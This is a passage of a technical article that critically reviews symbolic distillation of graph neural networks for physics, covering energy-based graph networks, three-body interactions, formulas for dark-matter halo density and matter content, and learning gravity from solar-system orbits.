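If the graph networks' final number of active message components matched the system, as the paper says, the pruning target must have been 2. A target of 5 would have left five active components, whether or not they were needed to represent the force. SymTorch's tutorial notebook, *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, presents pruning only as a new way to encourage sparse messages.

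Pruning could still help to find an unknown dimension. For a system in the plane, a modeller could set a target of one active component and record the validation error throughout training. With the 2026 schedule, the network would spend about 19,000 updates, a little under two passes through the training data, with two active components before dropping to one. The error should stay low down to two components, then rise and stay high, because one number cannot represent a force in the plane. A single run would then find the dimension, whereas the 2019 approach needs several. Tan and colleagues do not report such a test.

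Pruning is not clearly more accurate than the bottleneck model. Its test error is lower for the 1/r² force but higher for the other three systems. L1 and KL are the only constrained models that do not need the dimension specified for training. In 2026, 10 of their 16 components had the correct form, compared with all 16 for the bottleneck and pruning models.

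## Energies instead of forces, and interactions among three bodies

The total energy of a system is a sum with one term for each particle and each pair, so the linearity argument applies to it as it does to the net force on a particle. Energy is also a single number in any number of dimensions, unlike force. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues therefore applied the same method to energies.

### From energy to acceleration

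In the earlier gravity example, particle 1 has mass 2 and sits at the origin. A particle of mass 1 sits one unit to its right, and a particle of mass 4 sits two units above it. The potential energy of a pair is minus the product of the masses divided by the distance, which gives −2 and −4 for the two pairs that include particle 1. If particle 1 moves 0.01 to the right, these energies become −2.0202 and −3.99995, so their sum falls by about 0.02. The energy falls by 2 per unit of distance, so the force to the right is 2. Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 1, as before.

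Hamiltonian mechanics does this for every particle at once. The Hamiltonian $\mathcal{H}$ is the total energy as a function of all positions $\mathbf{q}$ and momenta $\mathbf{p}$, where momentum is mass times velocity. Hamilton's equations then give the motion:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{q}}{dt} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial \mathbf{p}}, \qquad \frac{d\mathbf{p}}{dt} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial \mathbf{q}}$$

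The network only needs to output $\mathcal{H}$, because automatic differentiation can compute its derivatives. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) tested this idea on a mass on a spring, an ideal pendulum and measurements from a real pendulum. *Hamiltonian Graph Networks with ODE Integrators* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Bapst and colleagues, 2019) extended it to graph networks, which were trained on systems of four to nine particles joined by springs.

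Their results suggest that an energy-based network is more likely to learn the actual physics. They trained their networks through a numerical integrator, a routine that turns rates of change into a trajectory. A network that output the rates of change directly always got worse with a different integrator, so it had learned something that worked only with the training integrator. The energy-based network usually improved with a more accurate integrator.

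Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues also found that ReLU, a common activation function, worked badly here. The function a ReLU network computes is made of flat pieces, so the slope of the energy, and therefore the force, is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. They used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, instead.

### The flattened network

In that 2019 graph network, the edges and nodes produced vectors of 64 numbers, and a further learned function turned the summed vectors into one energy. No part of the network had to be the energy of a particular pair. Cranmer and colleagues removed this last function and called the result the flattened Hamiltonian graph network, or FlatHGN:

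$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_i \mathcal{H}_{\text{self}}(\mathbf{v}_i) + \sum_{k} \mathcal{H}_{\text{pair}}(\mathbf{v}_{r_k}, \mathbf{v}_{s_k})$$

The second sum runs over all messages, where $r_k$ and $s_k$ are the receiver and sender of message $k$. Both functions are multilayer perceptrons with a single output. For gravity, they should learn $p^2/2m$ and $-m_1 m_2 / 2r$. The pair energy is halved because each pair occurs twice in the graph, once in each direction. The derivative of the total energy with respect to one particle's position has contributions from that particle's own energy, the messages it receives and the messages it sends.

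One message component is enough for the FlatHGN because the energy is a scalar and no learned node update function acts on the sum to decode an elaborate message. The model therefore needs no penalty to reduce the number of components.

Cranmer and colleagues did penalise $\mathcal{H}_{\text{pair}}$, but to discourage the network from moving terms into it from $\mathcal{H}_{\text{self}}$. In a four-body system, for example, every particle receives three messages, so the network could add the receiver's $p^2/6m$ to each message and set $\mathcal{H}_{\text{self}}$ to zero. The total energy and the motion would stay the same, but the pair function would no longer be a pure interaction energy. The paper does not give the penalty's form or weight.

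### Accuracy compared with the force-based models

The table compares the FlatHGN's test errors with the lowest error among the four force-based models of 2020.

| Interaction | FlatHGN, 2D | Best force-based, 2D | FlatHGN, 3D | Best force-based, 3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge | 55 | 49 | 3.5 | 0.94 |
| 1/r | 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.050 |
| 1/r² | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Spring | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
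| Damped spring | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Discontinuous | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The FlatHGN's error differs widely from the L1 model's on some datasets, although Cranmer and colleagues call the two models comparable on all of them. Its error is nine times lower for springs in space and almost four times higher for charges in space. The steepness of the force at short range can't fully explain the result for charges, because 1/r² gravity is just as steep and the FlatHGN has the lowest error of any model there. The table gives only one number per case, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

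Another oddity of the damped springs is that the FlatHGN's errors are only slightly higher than those of the other models. A Hamiltonian that does not depend on time conserves energy, whereas drag removes it, so the FlatHGN should not be able to model drag properly. Its low errors could be explained if training scored only accelerations, as it did for the force-based models. An energy term proportional to $\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{p}/m$ would then produce drag in the equation for $d\mathbf{p}/dt$, and the wrong velocity it gives in the equation for $d\mathbf{q}/dt$ would not affect the score.

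With such training, however, the network could not have learned the kinetic energy, because $p^2/2m$ does not contain the position and so has no effect on accelerations. Cranmer and colleagues report that they recovered the same kinetic energy for every system, although they don't give the expression. They may therefore have included velocities in the loss too, in which case it is unclear how the model handled drag.

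### The freedom to add constants

For charges, symbolic regression on the pair function returned

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{pair}} \approx \frac{0.0019\, q_1 q_2}{r} - 0.0112 - 0.00143\, q_1 - 0.00112\, q_1 q_2$$

The first term has the form of the simulated potential. The other three contain no position or momentum, so they vanish when the network differentiates the energy. For example, two opposite charges with $q_1 = 1$ have a pair energy of −0.01341 at a distance of 1 and −0.01246 at a distance of 2. The difference of 0.00095 comes entirely from the first term. The network can add any function of the masses and charges to the pair energy without changing its predictions.

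A linear fit, which worked well for forces, therefore cannot check the model. The added terms differ from pair to pair, so they look like errors in the fit. If we take the formula above as exact and fit it to the true potential $q_1 q_2 / r$ at the simulations' starting positions, the fit explains less than a tenth of the variance in three dimensions and a little over half in two, even though the network's forces would have the right form in both cases.

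Cranmer and colleagues conclude that they must rely on symbolic regression to verify the energy. A simpler check, which they don't report, is to differentiate the pair energy, add the results for both directions of the pair, and compare the total with the true force. The first two steps remove the unwanted terms.

The coefficient of 0.0019 is harder to explain, because the FlatHGN can't rescale its summed messages as a force-based network can. The simulated potential is $q_1 q_2 / r$ and each pair counts twice, so the coefficient should be 0.5. A coefficient of 0.0019 would make the forces about 260 times too weak. A change of units before training could account for this, but the paper doesn't mention one and treats the factor as arbitrary. The formula is therefore evidence for the form of the law but not for its strength.

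It is also the only energy formula in the paper, although Cranmer and colleagues state that they can extract potentials for all their systems. Their table of successes and failures omits the FlatHGN, and Tan and colleagues compared only force-based models in 2026. Others have kept the split into particle and pair energies. Sunder's *Learning Verifiable Mathematical Laws for Scientific Agents via Graph-Hamiltonian World Models* uses it with a fixed list of candidate energy terms, which reduces the search for a law to ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients.

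### Where sums over pairs stop

All of these models assume that the total force or energy is a sum over pairs. Some interactions are not. Three neutral atoms, such as argon atoms, have a small energy that depends on the shape of the triangle they form. Axilrod and Teller derived it in 1943:

$$V = \frac{\nu}{P^3}\,\big(1 + 3\, c_1 c_2 c_3\big)$$

Here $P$ is the product of the triangle's three sides, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the cosines of its angles, and $\nu$ sets the strength. With $\nu = 1$, an equilateral triangle with sides of 1 has an energy of 1.375, and the atoms repel each other. Three atoms in a straight line, spaced one unit apart, have an energy of −0.25 and attract each other.

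No sum of pair energies can reproduce $V$. If one atom moves very far away, $V$ goes to zero, whatever the distance between the other two. A sum of pair energies could do the same only if the energy of the remaining two atoms did not depend on the distance between them. This applies to every pair, so the sum would be constant, but $V$ is not.

The FlatHGN therefore can't represent the Axilrod–Teller energy. A force-based network with 100 message components could still predict the motion by sending encoded positions instead of forces. But fitting a formula to one message would not recover the law, because there is no force between two particles for the message to represent.

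Networks that pass messages several times can learn interactions among three bodies. In *Peering inside the black box*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2024) trained networks with three rounds of messages on liquid methane and water, with each molecule reduced to one bead. They traced the predicted energy back through the network to groups of two or three beads. The three-body part was close to zero for methane but very important for water, where one portion of it favoured angles of about 50 to 60 degrees. As a check, they fitted a model with only pair energies, which reproduced the structure of methane but not the angles in water. Their method gives curves of each group's contribution, not a formula.

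Another option is to build the triangles into the network. *A Universal Graph Deep Learning Interatomic Potential for the Periodic Table* (2022) describes a network that updates the vector for each pair of atoms using the angles to neighbouring atoms. Researchers can also use trained networks to estimate how many bodies interact at once. Jannesari Ghomsheh, Koch and Hormozi (2026) did this in *Probing the many-body energy landscape of a soft glass* by varying the settings of a message-passing network.

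### A three-body formula

*Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (Kalabalık, Çağlar and colleagues, 2026) obtained a formula for the Axilrod–Teller energy, but it used a single multilayer perceptron instead of a graph network, so there are no messages. The perceptron takes the three distances and the cosines of the three angles and returns the potential energy of the whole triangle. It works only for three particles, which in this paper are identical and move in a plane.

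A Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, and like a Hamiltonian it determines the motion through its derivatives. Kalabalık and colleagues supplied the exact kinetic energy, so the network had to learn only the potential. The equations then reduce to mass times acceleration equals minus the slope of the potential. They trained the network by comparing accelerations and never used the true energy.

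In the main experiment, they simulated only the three-body part. They sampled 120,000 triangles and used exact accelerations, although the abstract refers to trajectories. The choice of triangles mattered a lot because the force falls with the tenth power of the triangle's size. When most distances were drawn from the short range, the error for equilateral triangles was below 1% at sides between about 0.62 and 1.2. When distances were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the error was around 100% or more at every size.

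Symbolic regression on the trained network returned

$$V \approx 0.9 + \frac{1.0}{P^3}\,\big(1 + 3\, c_1 c_2 c_3\big) + 0.007\,(r_{23} + r_{31})$$

The strength of 1.0 and the exponent of 3 on the product of the distances both match the simulation. This exponent makes the energy fall with the ninth power of the triangle's size. The 0.9 is another harmless constant. The last term is a small error of the network, because it contains only two of the three sides, $r_{23}$ and $r_{31}$, and so treats the three identical particles differently. The search also found the law without a ready-made cube operator.

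When the search was given only the distances, it did not find the law. Its best formula had no angular term and an R² of about 0.4, even though the distances determine the angles. With the cosines included, two searches can return correct formulas that look different but agree on every triangle. In any triangle, the squares of the three cosines plus twice their product add up to 1, so the bracket with the cosines can also be written as $2.5 - 1.5(c_1^2 + c_2^2 + c_3^2)$.

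Real atoms also attract and repel in pairs, and this much larger effect can hide the three-body part. Kalabalık and colleagues added a Lennard-Jones potential, a standard pair energy for atoms such as argon. At a realistic strength for argon, the three-body term contributed a median acceleration of 0.009, while a network trained on the pair energy alone had a median error of 0.045. A network trained on both together did not detect the three-body part. When they supplied the exact pair energy and trained the network only on the remainder, the median error fell to 0.00011. When the three-body term was ten times stronger, the network learned both parts without being given the pair energy, but as one combined energy. They report formula searches only for the isolated three-body interaction.

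A separate test used simulated trajectories, with accelerations estimated from recorded positions. The search again found the right form, with a strength of 1.016 and an angular coefficient of 2.98 instead of 3. Kalabalık and colleagues then added noise to the positions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, for particles typically about one unit apart, caused a 27% error in the estimated accelerations, because the estimate divides by the square of the time step, which was 0.005. Three times as much noise raised the error to 78%. The network averaged out much of this error, and its own errors on new trajectories were 5.8% and 7.6%. At each noise level, one of two searches returned the correct form with small extra terms, and the strengths were 0.99 and 0.97.

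For a larger system, one could apply the same function to every group of three particles and add up the energies. Eight particles form 56 such groups, and each would still contribute a single number. Kalabalık and colleagues do not test this approach.

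## Dark-matter simulations, where the formula is not known in advance

In the n-body experiments, Cranmer and colleagues could compare every formula with the force they had simulated. In 2020 they also tried the method on a problem with no known formula, predicting the density around a dark-matter halo from the other halos nearby. One can judge a formula for this problem only by its accuracy, how well it works on unfamiliar data, and whether its parts make physical sense.

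### Predicting the density around a halo

The halos come from Quijote, a public collection of simulations of dark matter moving under its own gravity. Cranmer and colleagues used a single simulation at its last time step, which represents the universe today. It contains 215,854 halos, each with a mass, a position and a velocity. For every halo the network had to predict the overdensity at its centre,

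$$\delta_i = \frac{\rho_i - \langle\rho\rangle}{\langle\rho\rangle}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the density of matter, smoothed over a region around the halo, and $\langle\rho\rangle$ is the average density. An overdensity of 0 means average surroundings, and 1 means twice the average density.

Two halos are connected if they are less than 50 distance units apart, where one unit is roughly 3 million light years. This gives 30,437,218 directed links. The paper reports an average of 71 neighbours per halo, but dividing the number of links by the number of halos gives 141, so each pair must have been counted only once to get 71.

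Unlike the n-body problem, this one involves no motion, and the target is one number per halo instead of an acceleration. Nobody knew how many components a message should have, so Cranmer and colleagues started with 100 and used the L1 penalty to shrink the unneeded ones. They kept the penalty's weight at 0.01 but widened the hidden layers from 300 to 500 units.

After training, one message component had a standard deviation of about 10⁻², and the standard deviations of the other 99 were all below 10⁻⁸. This is the clearest success of the L1 penalty in the paper, because nothing required the network to use only one component. The result also agrees with the linearity argument. The mass in a region is a sum over the objects in it, and the overdensity is a single number, so one summed component is enough.

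### Joining two formulas

For the halos, Cranmer and colleagues replaced the whole network with formulas, not just the message function. They recorded the active message component for random pairs of halos and fitted a formula to it. Then they recorded the output of the node update function for random halos, along with each halo's own properties and its summed message, and fitted a second formula to that. Substituting the first formula into the second gives an equation that goes directly from a catalogue of halos to an overdensity:

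$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{S_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (M_j + C_4)\, w(r_{ij}), \qquad w(r) = \frac{1}{C_5 + (C_6\, r)^{C_7}}$$

$M$ is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between halos $i$ and $j$, $w$ is the weight a neighbour gets at that distance, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are constants. Velocities do not appear in the formula, although the network received them as input.

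Symbolic regression gives values for the constants, but these contain two sources of error, because the network only approximates the data and the formulas only approximate the network. Cranmer and colleagues therefore kept the form of the equation, which they had derived from the network, and refitted the constants directly to the true overdensities from the simulation.

The refitted constants are $C_1 = -0.156$, $C_2 = 3.80$, $C_3 = 0.0809$, $C_4 = 0.438$, $C_5 = 7.06$, $C_6 = 15.5$ and $C_7 = 20.3$. Suppose a halo of mass 1 has ten close neighbours, also of mass 1, and no others near enough to contribute. Each neighbour adds 1.438/7.06, or about 0.204, to $S_i$, so $S_i$ is 2.04. Dividing by 3.88 and subtracting 0.156 gives an overdensity of 0.37. If the central halo has mass 10 instead, the divisor rises to 4.61 and the overdensity falls to 0.29.

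For a given central halo, the prediction is a linear function of the summed message plus a constant. The derivation for forces gives the same form, including a slope that may depend on the receiver's state.

Cranmer and colleagues repeated the whole procedure without masses and obtained a similar formula:

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{S_i}{C_2 + C_3 V_i S_i}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (V_{ij} + C_4)\, w(r_{ij})$$

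Here $V_i$ is the halo's own speed, and $V_{ij}$, the relative speed of two halos, replaces the neighbour's mass in the formula. The weight $w$ has the same form as before, but all the constants have new values.

### How accurate the formulas are

For comparison, Cranmer and colleagues fitted a formula of their own design, based on known scaling arguments. It adds up the masses of all halos within 20 distance units and multiplies the total by a factor that depends on the central halo's mass:

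$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + (C_2 + C_3 M_i) \sum_{r_{ij} < 20} M_j$$

| Formula | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- |
| The same constant for every halo | 0.421 |
| Hand-designed | 0.121 |
| From the network, without masses | 0.120 |
| From the network, with masses | 0.0882 |

The formula with masses has an error 27% below that of the hand-designed one. The hand-designed formula is not a strong baseline, because Cranmer and colleagues built it themselves for this comparison, with three adjustable constants and a radius they fixed in advance. They nevertheless find it "quite surprising" that the formula with masses is more accurate than one designed by scientists. They also don't report the network's own error on the full data, which would show how much accuracy is lost by replacing the network with the formula.

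The formula without masses has practically the same error as the hand-designed formula, which uses them. Cranmer and colleagues explain this by treating relative speed as a stand-in for mass, since a heavier halo pulls its surroundings to higher speeds. That may be right, but every neighbour also contributes a constant, $C_4 = 1.54$, whatever its speed. The formula therefore partly counts nearby halos, and a higher count itself suggests a higher density. A formula that only counted halos would show how much the speeds improve the prediction, but the paper does not include one.

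### What the distance term does

Cranmer and colleagues explain the distance term by saying that closer halos should matter more, so the sum "scales inversely with distance". The fitted constants describe something else. They leave the weight almost unchanged up to a certain distance and then cut it off. The weight drops to half its central value where $(C_6 r)^{C_7}$ equals $C_5$, which is at

$$r_0 = \frac{C_5^{1/C_7}}{C_6} = \frac{7.06^{1/20.3}}{15.5} \approx 0.0710$$

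With an exponent of 20.3, a neighbour at 80% of this distance has 99% of the full weight. The weight falls to 89% at 90% of the distance, 13% at 110% and 2% at 120%. Two neighbours well within this distance get almost the same weight, even if one is five times closer.

The constants in the formula without masses are quite different ($C_5$ is 50.165, $C_6$ is 18.94 and $C_7$ is 13.21), but they also give a step at 0.0710. The two formulas were fitted separately, and their step distances agree to three digits.

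The hand-designed formula also has a step, at 20 distance units, which Cranmer and colleagues call "the smoothing radius". The fitted value of 0.0710 may be the same distance in other units, but the paper doesn't give the unit of length for the fitted constants. A Quijote simulation fills a cube 1,000 units wide, which is consistent with the number of links. If the fitted unit were the width of the cube, the step would be at 71 units, farther away than any linked halo. If it were the linking distance of 50, the step would be at 3.6 units, and in an evenly filled cube only about one in 25 spheres of that radius would contain another halo. A third possibility is the standard deviation of the positions, since it is common to divide a network's inputs by their standard deviation. For positions spread evenly over 1,000 units this is about 289, which would put the step at 0.0710 × 289, or 20.5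 units.

So the step very probably lies at the smoothing radius. This is an inference from the published numbers. Cranmer and colleagues don't state it, and they don't give the shape of the region over which they smoothed the density. The steepness of the step suggests a sphere with a sharp edge. In the formula with masses, the weight falls from 90% to 10% as the distance grows by 24%, whereas under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) window the distance would grow almost fivefold over the same fall. Some blurring is natural even with a sharp edge, because a halo near the edge has part of its surrounding matter on the other side.

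If this is right, the distance term reflects how the analysts defined the target, not a law about how halos affect one another. The target is the density within about 20 units, so the network learned to add up what lies within that distance, and the symbolic search recovered that radius. This is a success for the method, since the network's inputs didn't state the radius, but it isn't a discovery of new physics. An easy test would be to smooth the density over 10 or 30 units, train again, and see whether the step moves to the new radius.

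### What remains of the new formula

The hand-designed formula already has a sharp edge at 20 units, so the edge alone cannot explain the new formula's lower error. The new formula differs in two ways besides its slightly softer and wider edge.

One difference is that each neighbour contributes its mass plus 0.438. If both fits used the same mass unit, a neighbour of mass 1 raises the overdensity around a light halo by almost the same amount in both, 0.054 in the new formula and 0.053 in the old. A neighbour of mass 0.2 counts more than twice as much in the new formula, and one of mass 5 counts about a quarter less. The added constant makes sense because much of the dark matter lies outside the halos in the catalogue, and even a light halo is a sign of such matter nearby. Nico Hamaus and colleagues had already found in 2010 that weighting halos by mass plus a constant traces the dark matter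 better than weighting by mass alone.

The other difference is the effect of the central halo's mass. A heavier central halo raises the predicted overdensity in the hand-designed formula but lowers it in the new one, as in the example above, even though the halo's own mass presumably lies inside the smoothed region. Cranmer and colleagues say the new formula captures the known relationship between a halo's mass and its environment, but they describe its differences from the hand-designed one as "less clear" and leave a detailed interpretation to a later study.

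The paper does not report a version of the hand-designed formula with only one of these changes, so readers cannot tell whether the lower error comes from the added constant, the central mass or the adjusted edge.

### Testing on denser surroundings

Cranmer and colleagues tested whether the formula generalizes better than the network beyond the range of the training data. They withheld the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1, trained a new network on the rest, and ran the symbolic search again. They obtained a formula of the same form and fitted its constants without the withheld halos.

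| Mean absolute error | Halos used in training | Hidden halos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

Within the range it was trained on, the network is more accurate than the formula extracted from it. On the held-out halos, the network's error more than doubles, while the formula's rises by only 10%. The formula's constants also hardly change. For example, $C_2$ goes from 3.80 to 3.77 and $C_4$ from 0.438 to 0.442, and the step stays at 0.0707.

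This stability would be expected if the formula mostly adds up the matter inside a fixed sphere. The sphere is the same size in dense and sparse regions, so doubling the matter inside it doubles the density in both. The network has to approximate this linear relationship from examples that don't include the high densities. The hand-designed formula is linear in the same way and might have done equally well on the test, but Cranmer and colleagues give no result for it.

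The published errors are also slightly inconsistent. The formula fitted to 80% of the data has an average error of 0.083, weighted by the shares of halos. The formula fitted to all the data has a higher error, 0.0882, even though its constants could have taken the same values. The errors may come from different samples of halos, or the fit may have minimised something other than the mean absolute error. The gap between network and formula on the hidden halos is ten times larger than this discrepancy, so the main result still holds.

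All the halos in the test come from the same simulation, with one set of cosmological parameters and at one moment. The test shows that the formula extends to denser regions, but not that its constants would hold in another simulated universe.

### Estimating how much matter a universe contains

Shao and colleagues worked with thousands of simulated universes instead of one. They estimated $\Omega_m$, the fraction of a universe's energy density that is matter, from a catalogue of halo positions and speeds. Each simulation is a cube 25 $h^{-1}$ Mpc wide, about 120 million light years, and $\Omega_m$ varies between 0.1 and 0.5 across the simulations.

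The network needs one more function than those described so far, because its output belongs to the whole catalogue and not to a single halo:

$$\mathbf{e}_{ij} = \phi^e(v_i, v_j, \alpha_{ij}, \beta_{ij}, \gamma_{ij}), \qquad \mathbf{h}_i = \phi^v\Big(v_i, \sum_j \mathbf{e}_{ij}\Big), \qquad \Omega_m \approx \phi^u\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{h}_i\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ is the speed of halo $i$, standardized using the training data's mean (189 km/s) and standard deviation (129 km/s). $\gamma_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos as a fraction of the largest distance at which halos are linked. $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ij}$ are cosines of angles measured from the centre of the halo distribution. The first two functions work as before, and $\phi^u$ turns the total over all halos into the estimate.

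An earlier, larger network by the same group had an average relative error of 5.6%. To make the formula search easier, Shao and colleagues allowed only two components per message and two numbers per halo, and used only sums, whereas the earlier network had also used averages and maxima. The error rose to about 6.4%. For comparison, guessing 0.22 for every catalogue would give an error of about 38%.

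The network was trained on 800 of 1,000 simulations run with the code Gadget. Each simulation was turned into ten catalogues with different minimum halo masses, so that the network could not simply rely on the number of halos. The best linking distance was only 1.35 $h^{-1}$ Mpc, about 6.5 million light years.

### Five formulas for one number

The small network needs five formulas: two for the messages, two for the halo features $\mathbf{h}_i$ and one for the final estimate. Shao and colleagues fitted each one separately with PySR. With $u = v_i - v_j$ for the difference between the two halos' speeds, the message formulas are

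$$e_1 = 1.32\,|u + 0.21| + 0.12\,(u + 1.73 - \beta_{ij} - \gamma_{ij})$$

$$e_2 = |1.62\,u + 0.45| + 1.98\,u + 0.55$$

These formulas are slightly modified from the ones the search returned, which contained combinations such as $1.05\,v_i - v_j$. Shao and colleagues replaced those combinations with plain differences to treat a halo and its neighbour alike. The change lowered the error of the complete set from 7.1% to 6.7%.

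Both messages depend mostly on the difference between two speeds, and distance hardly matters once two halos are linked. Moving a neighbour from right beside a halo to the edge of the linking range changes $e_1$ by 0.12, about as much as changing its speed by 12 km/s. Positions therefore matter mainly because they determine which halos are linked, since the architecture imposes a sharp cut-off in distance.

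Shao and colleagues suggest that the speed difference measures the depth of the gravitational well that two halos share, and so stands in for mass. But the speed difference ignores direction, so two halos flying directly apart at 300 km/s each have a speed difference of zero and a relative speed of 600 km/s. The explanation better suits the 2020 formula without masses, which uses the relative speed.

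The second message formula equals $3.60\,u + 1.00$ where the expression between the bars is positive, and exactly a tenth of that, $0.36\,u + 0.10$, where it is negative. This matches the behavior of a leaky ReLU, a common activation function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor. The paper does not name the network's activation function, but the search seems to have recovered part of the network's own computation here rather than a physical relation.

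The first halo feature is

$$h_1 = 1.21^{v_i} \times 0.77^{\,3.29 \sum_j e_1 + \sum_j e_2} + 0.12$$

A halo moving at 318 km/s has $v_i = 1$. With no neighbours in range, its $h_1$ is 1.33. With one neighbour at 189 km/s, halfway to the edge of the linking range and with $\beta = 0$, the exponent is about 10.7 and $h_1$ falls to 0.19. Summing $h_1$ over all halos is therefore a bit like counting the isolated ones. The second halo feature contains the square root of a logarithm, and the last formula combines the totals of the two features, multiplies the result by 0.0004 and subtracts 0.103. Shao and colleagues do not try to interpret these later formulas, and they call their reading of the message formulas speculative.

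This formula is more an approximation of the network than a physical law, compared with the halo formula of 2020. It is far shorter than the network and almost as accurate, but nobody has shown why these particular functions should give the amount of matter in a universe.

### Other simulation codes

Different codes compute gravity by different numerical methods, so a network trained on one code might rely on that code's numerical quirks. Shao and colleagues tested both the network and the formulas on halos from five other codes that simulate only gravity: Abacus, CUBEP³M, Enzo, PKDGrav3 and Ramses. They also used hydrodynamic simulations, which add gas, stars and black holes. In a further test, they identified halos with SUBFIND instead of ROCKSTAR, the program that had identified the training halos.

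| Halo catalogues | Error of the network | Error of the formulas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gadget | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Abacus, CUBEP³M, PKDGrav3, Ramses | about 7% | about 8% |
| IllustrisTNG and SIMBA (hydrodynamic) | about 7% | about 7% |
| Gadget, with SUBFIND | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| IllustrisTNG, with SUBFIND | about 9.5% | about 9.5% |

The table omits Enzo because only one simulation used it, though the estimate for that simulation was also close. So for halos, what the network learned depends little on the simulation code. The formulas do not have a lower average error than the network in any row, but they do better on catalogues at either end of the range of minimum masses, where the network's estimates become biased and the formulas' estimates do not.

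### Galaxies and the tuned constant

Telescopes detect galaxies, not halos, and a large halo can hold many galaxies while a small one can hold none. When Shao and colleagues applied the network to galaxy catalogues from hydrodynamic simulations, its estimates were consistently off. The formulas also failed at first, but they worked much better when the 129 km/s scale that divides all the speeds became an adjustable constant with its own value for each set of simulations.

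| Simulations | Speed scale (km/s) | Error, all catalogues | Error, familiar galaxy numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASTRID | 126.5 | 15.35% | 9.76% |
| IllustrisTNG | 99.6 | 12.85% | 10.34% |
| Magneticum | 147.2 | 6.89% | 7.02% |
| SIMBA | 122.5 | 8.50% | 8.29% |
| SWIFT-EAGLE | 114.5 | 4.08% | 4.08% |
| SB28 | 100.0 | 16.17% | 12.24% |

The first five sets come from five different hydrodynamic codes. SB28 uses the same code as IllustrisTNG but varies 5 cosmological and 23 astrophysical parameters. The last column includes only catalogues with 1,000 to 6,000 galaxies, the range of halo numbers in the training data. The formulas tend to underestimate the amount of matter for catalogues with fewer galaxies than this and overestimate it for catalogues with more.

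It is remarkable, particularly for SB28, that formulas trained on gravity-only simulations work for galaxies at all. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental relation between $\Omega_m$ and how objects are distributed and move. But they chose each speed scale by fitting the estimates to catalogues whose true $\Omega_m$ they knew. In the real universe, $\Omega_m$ is unknown, and the best scale ranges from about 100 to 147 km/s depending on which simulation one trusts. They leave how to set the scale to future work.

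The low error for SWIFT-EAGLE is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because all 64 of these simulations have an $\Omega_m$ of 0.3 and start from the same random conditions. Adjusting a constant until the estimates centre on a single known value would make almost any formula look accurate.

Shao and colleagues report results with a tuned speed scale only for the formulas. They use the same scale to prepare the network's inputs, so it could be tuned there too. The comparison therefore also doesn't show that formulas carry over to galaxies better than networks do.

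### Catalogues with edges

In most of these simulations, the cube has periodic boundaries, so a halo near one face counts as a neighbour of the halos near the opposite face, as if copies of the cube surrounded it. The opposite edges of a real survey are not connected in this way. To imitate this, Shao and colleagues cut 100 cubes of the usual size out of a much larger IllustrisTNG simulation and did not link their opposite faces.

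All the estimates were then off by about the same amount, so the formulas needed a second adjustment, which added a constant of size 0.19 to the final formula. The true $\Omega_m$ in this simulation is 0.309. Even if the constant applies to the network's rescaled output, where 0 to 1 stands for 0.1 to 0.5, it changes the estimate by 0.076, a quarter of the true value. After this correction, the error was 11.1%. The same constant also corrected 27 ordinary IllustrisTNG simulations after the links across their faces were removed, leaving an error of 2.2%. This confirms that the missing links cause the offset. In a cube this small, about 29% of the volume lies within one linking distance of a face, so many galaxies lose neighbours. A larger survey would have a smaller share of its galaxies near an edge and would presumably need a different constant.

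The formulas also require each galaxy's full speed through space, while telescopes measure only the part of its motion along the line of sight. In a companion study, Natalí de Santi and colleagues trained a network directly on galaxies using only one component of each galaxy's velocity, which is closer to what a survey provides. Shao and colleagues' equations would have to change before anyone could apply them to such data.

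## Newton's law from observed solar system orbits

In the simulations, the network received every particle's mass as an input. No one can weigh a planet directly, so a network trained on real orbits has to learn the masses and the force law together. Lemos and colleagues did this for the solar system in 2022. *Rediscovering Newton's Gravity and Solar System Properties Using Deep Learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version, with a table of the learned masses and a variant of the network that failed.

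### The orbits

The data come from HORIZONS, a NASA service that gives the positions and velocities of solar system bodies at any requested time. Lemos and colleagues chose 31 bodies: the Sun, the eight planets and the 22 moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg. They took one snapshot every 30 minutes from January 1980 to January 2013 and calculated the accelerations from the changes in velocity. They used the first 30 years, about 526,000 snapshots, for training and the last three for validation. In 30 years, Saturn completes about one orbit, Uranus about a third of one, and Neptune less than a fifth.

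NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory computes the HORIZONS orbits from equations of motion that already contain the law of gravity, and adjusts the orbits until they match telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements. The result is still tied to the real solar system, because a badly wrong law could not match decades of measurements. Lemos and colleagues call these data noisy observations, but the orbits are smooth, so the study doesn't show that the method can cope with noisy positions, which badly distorted the estimated accelerations in the three-body experiments. The equations behind the orbits also include Einstein's corrections to Newton, but even for Mercury these change the acceleration by about one part in ten million, far too little to matter here.

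### A network with two of Newton's laws built in

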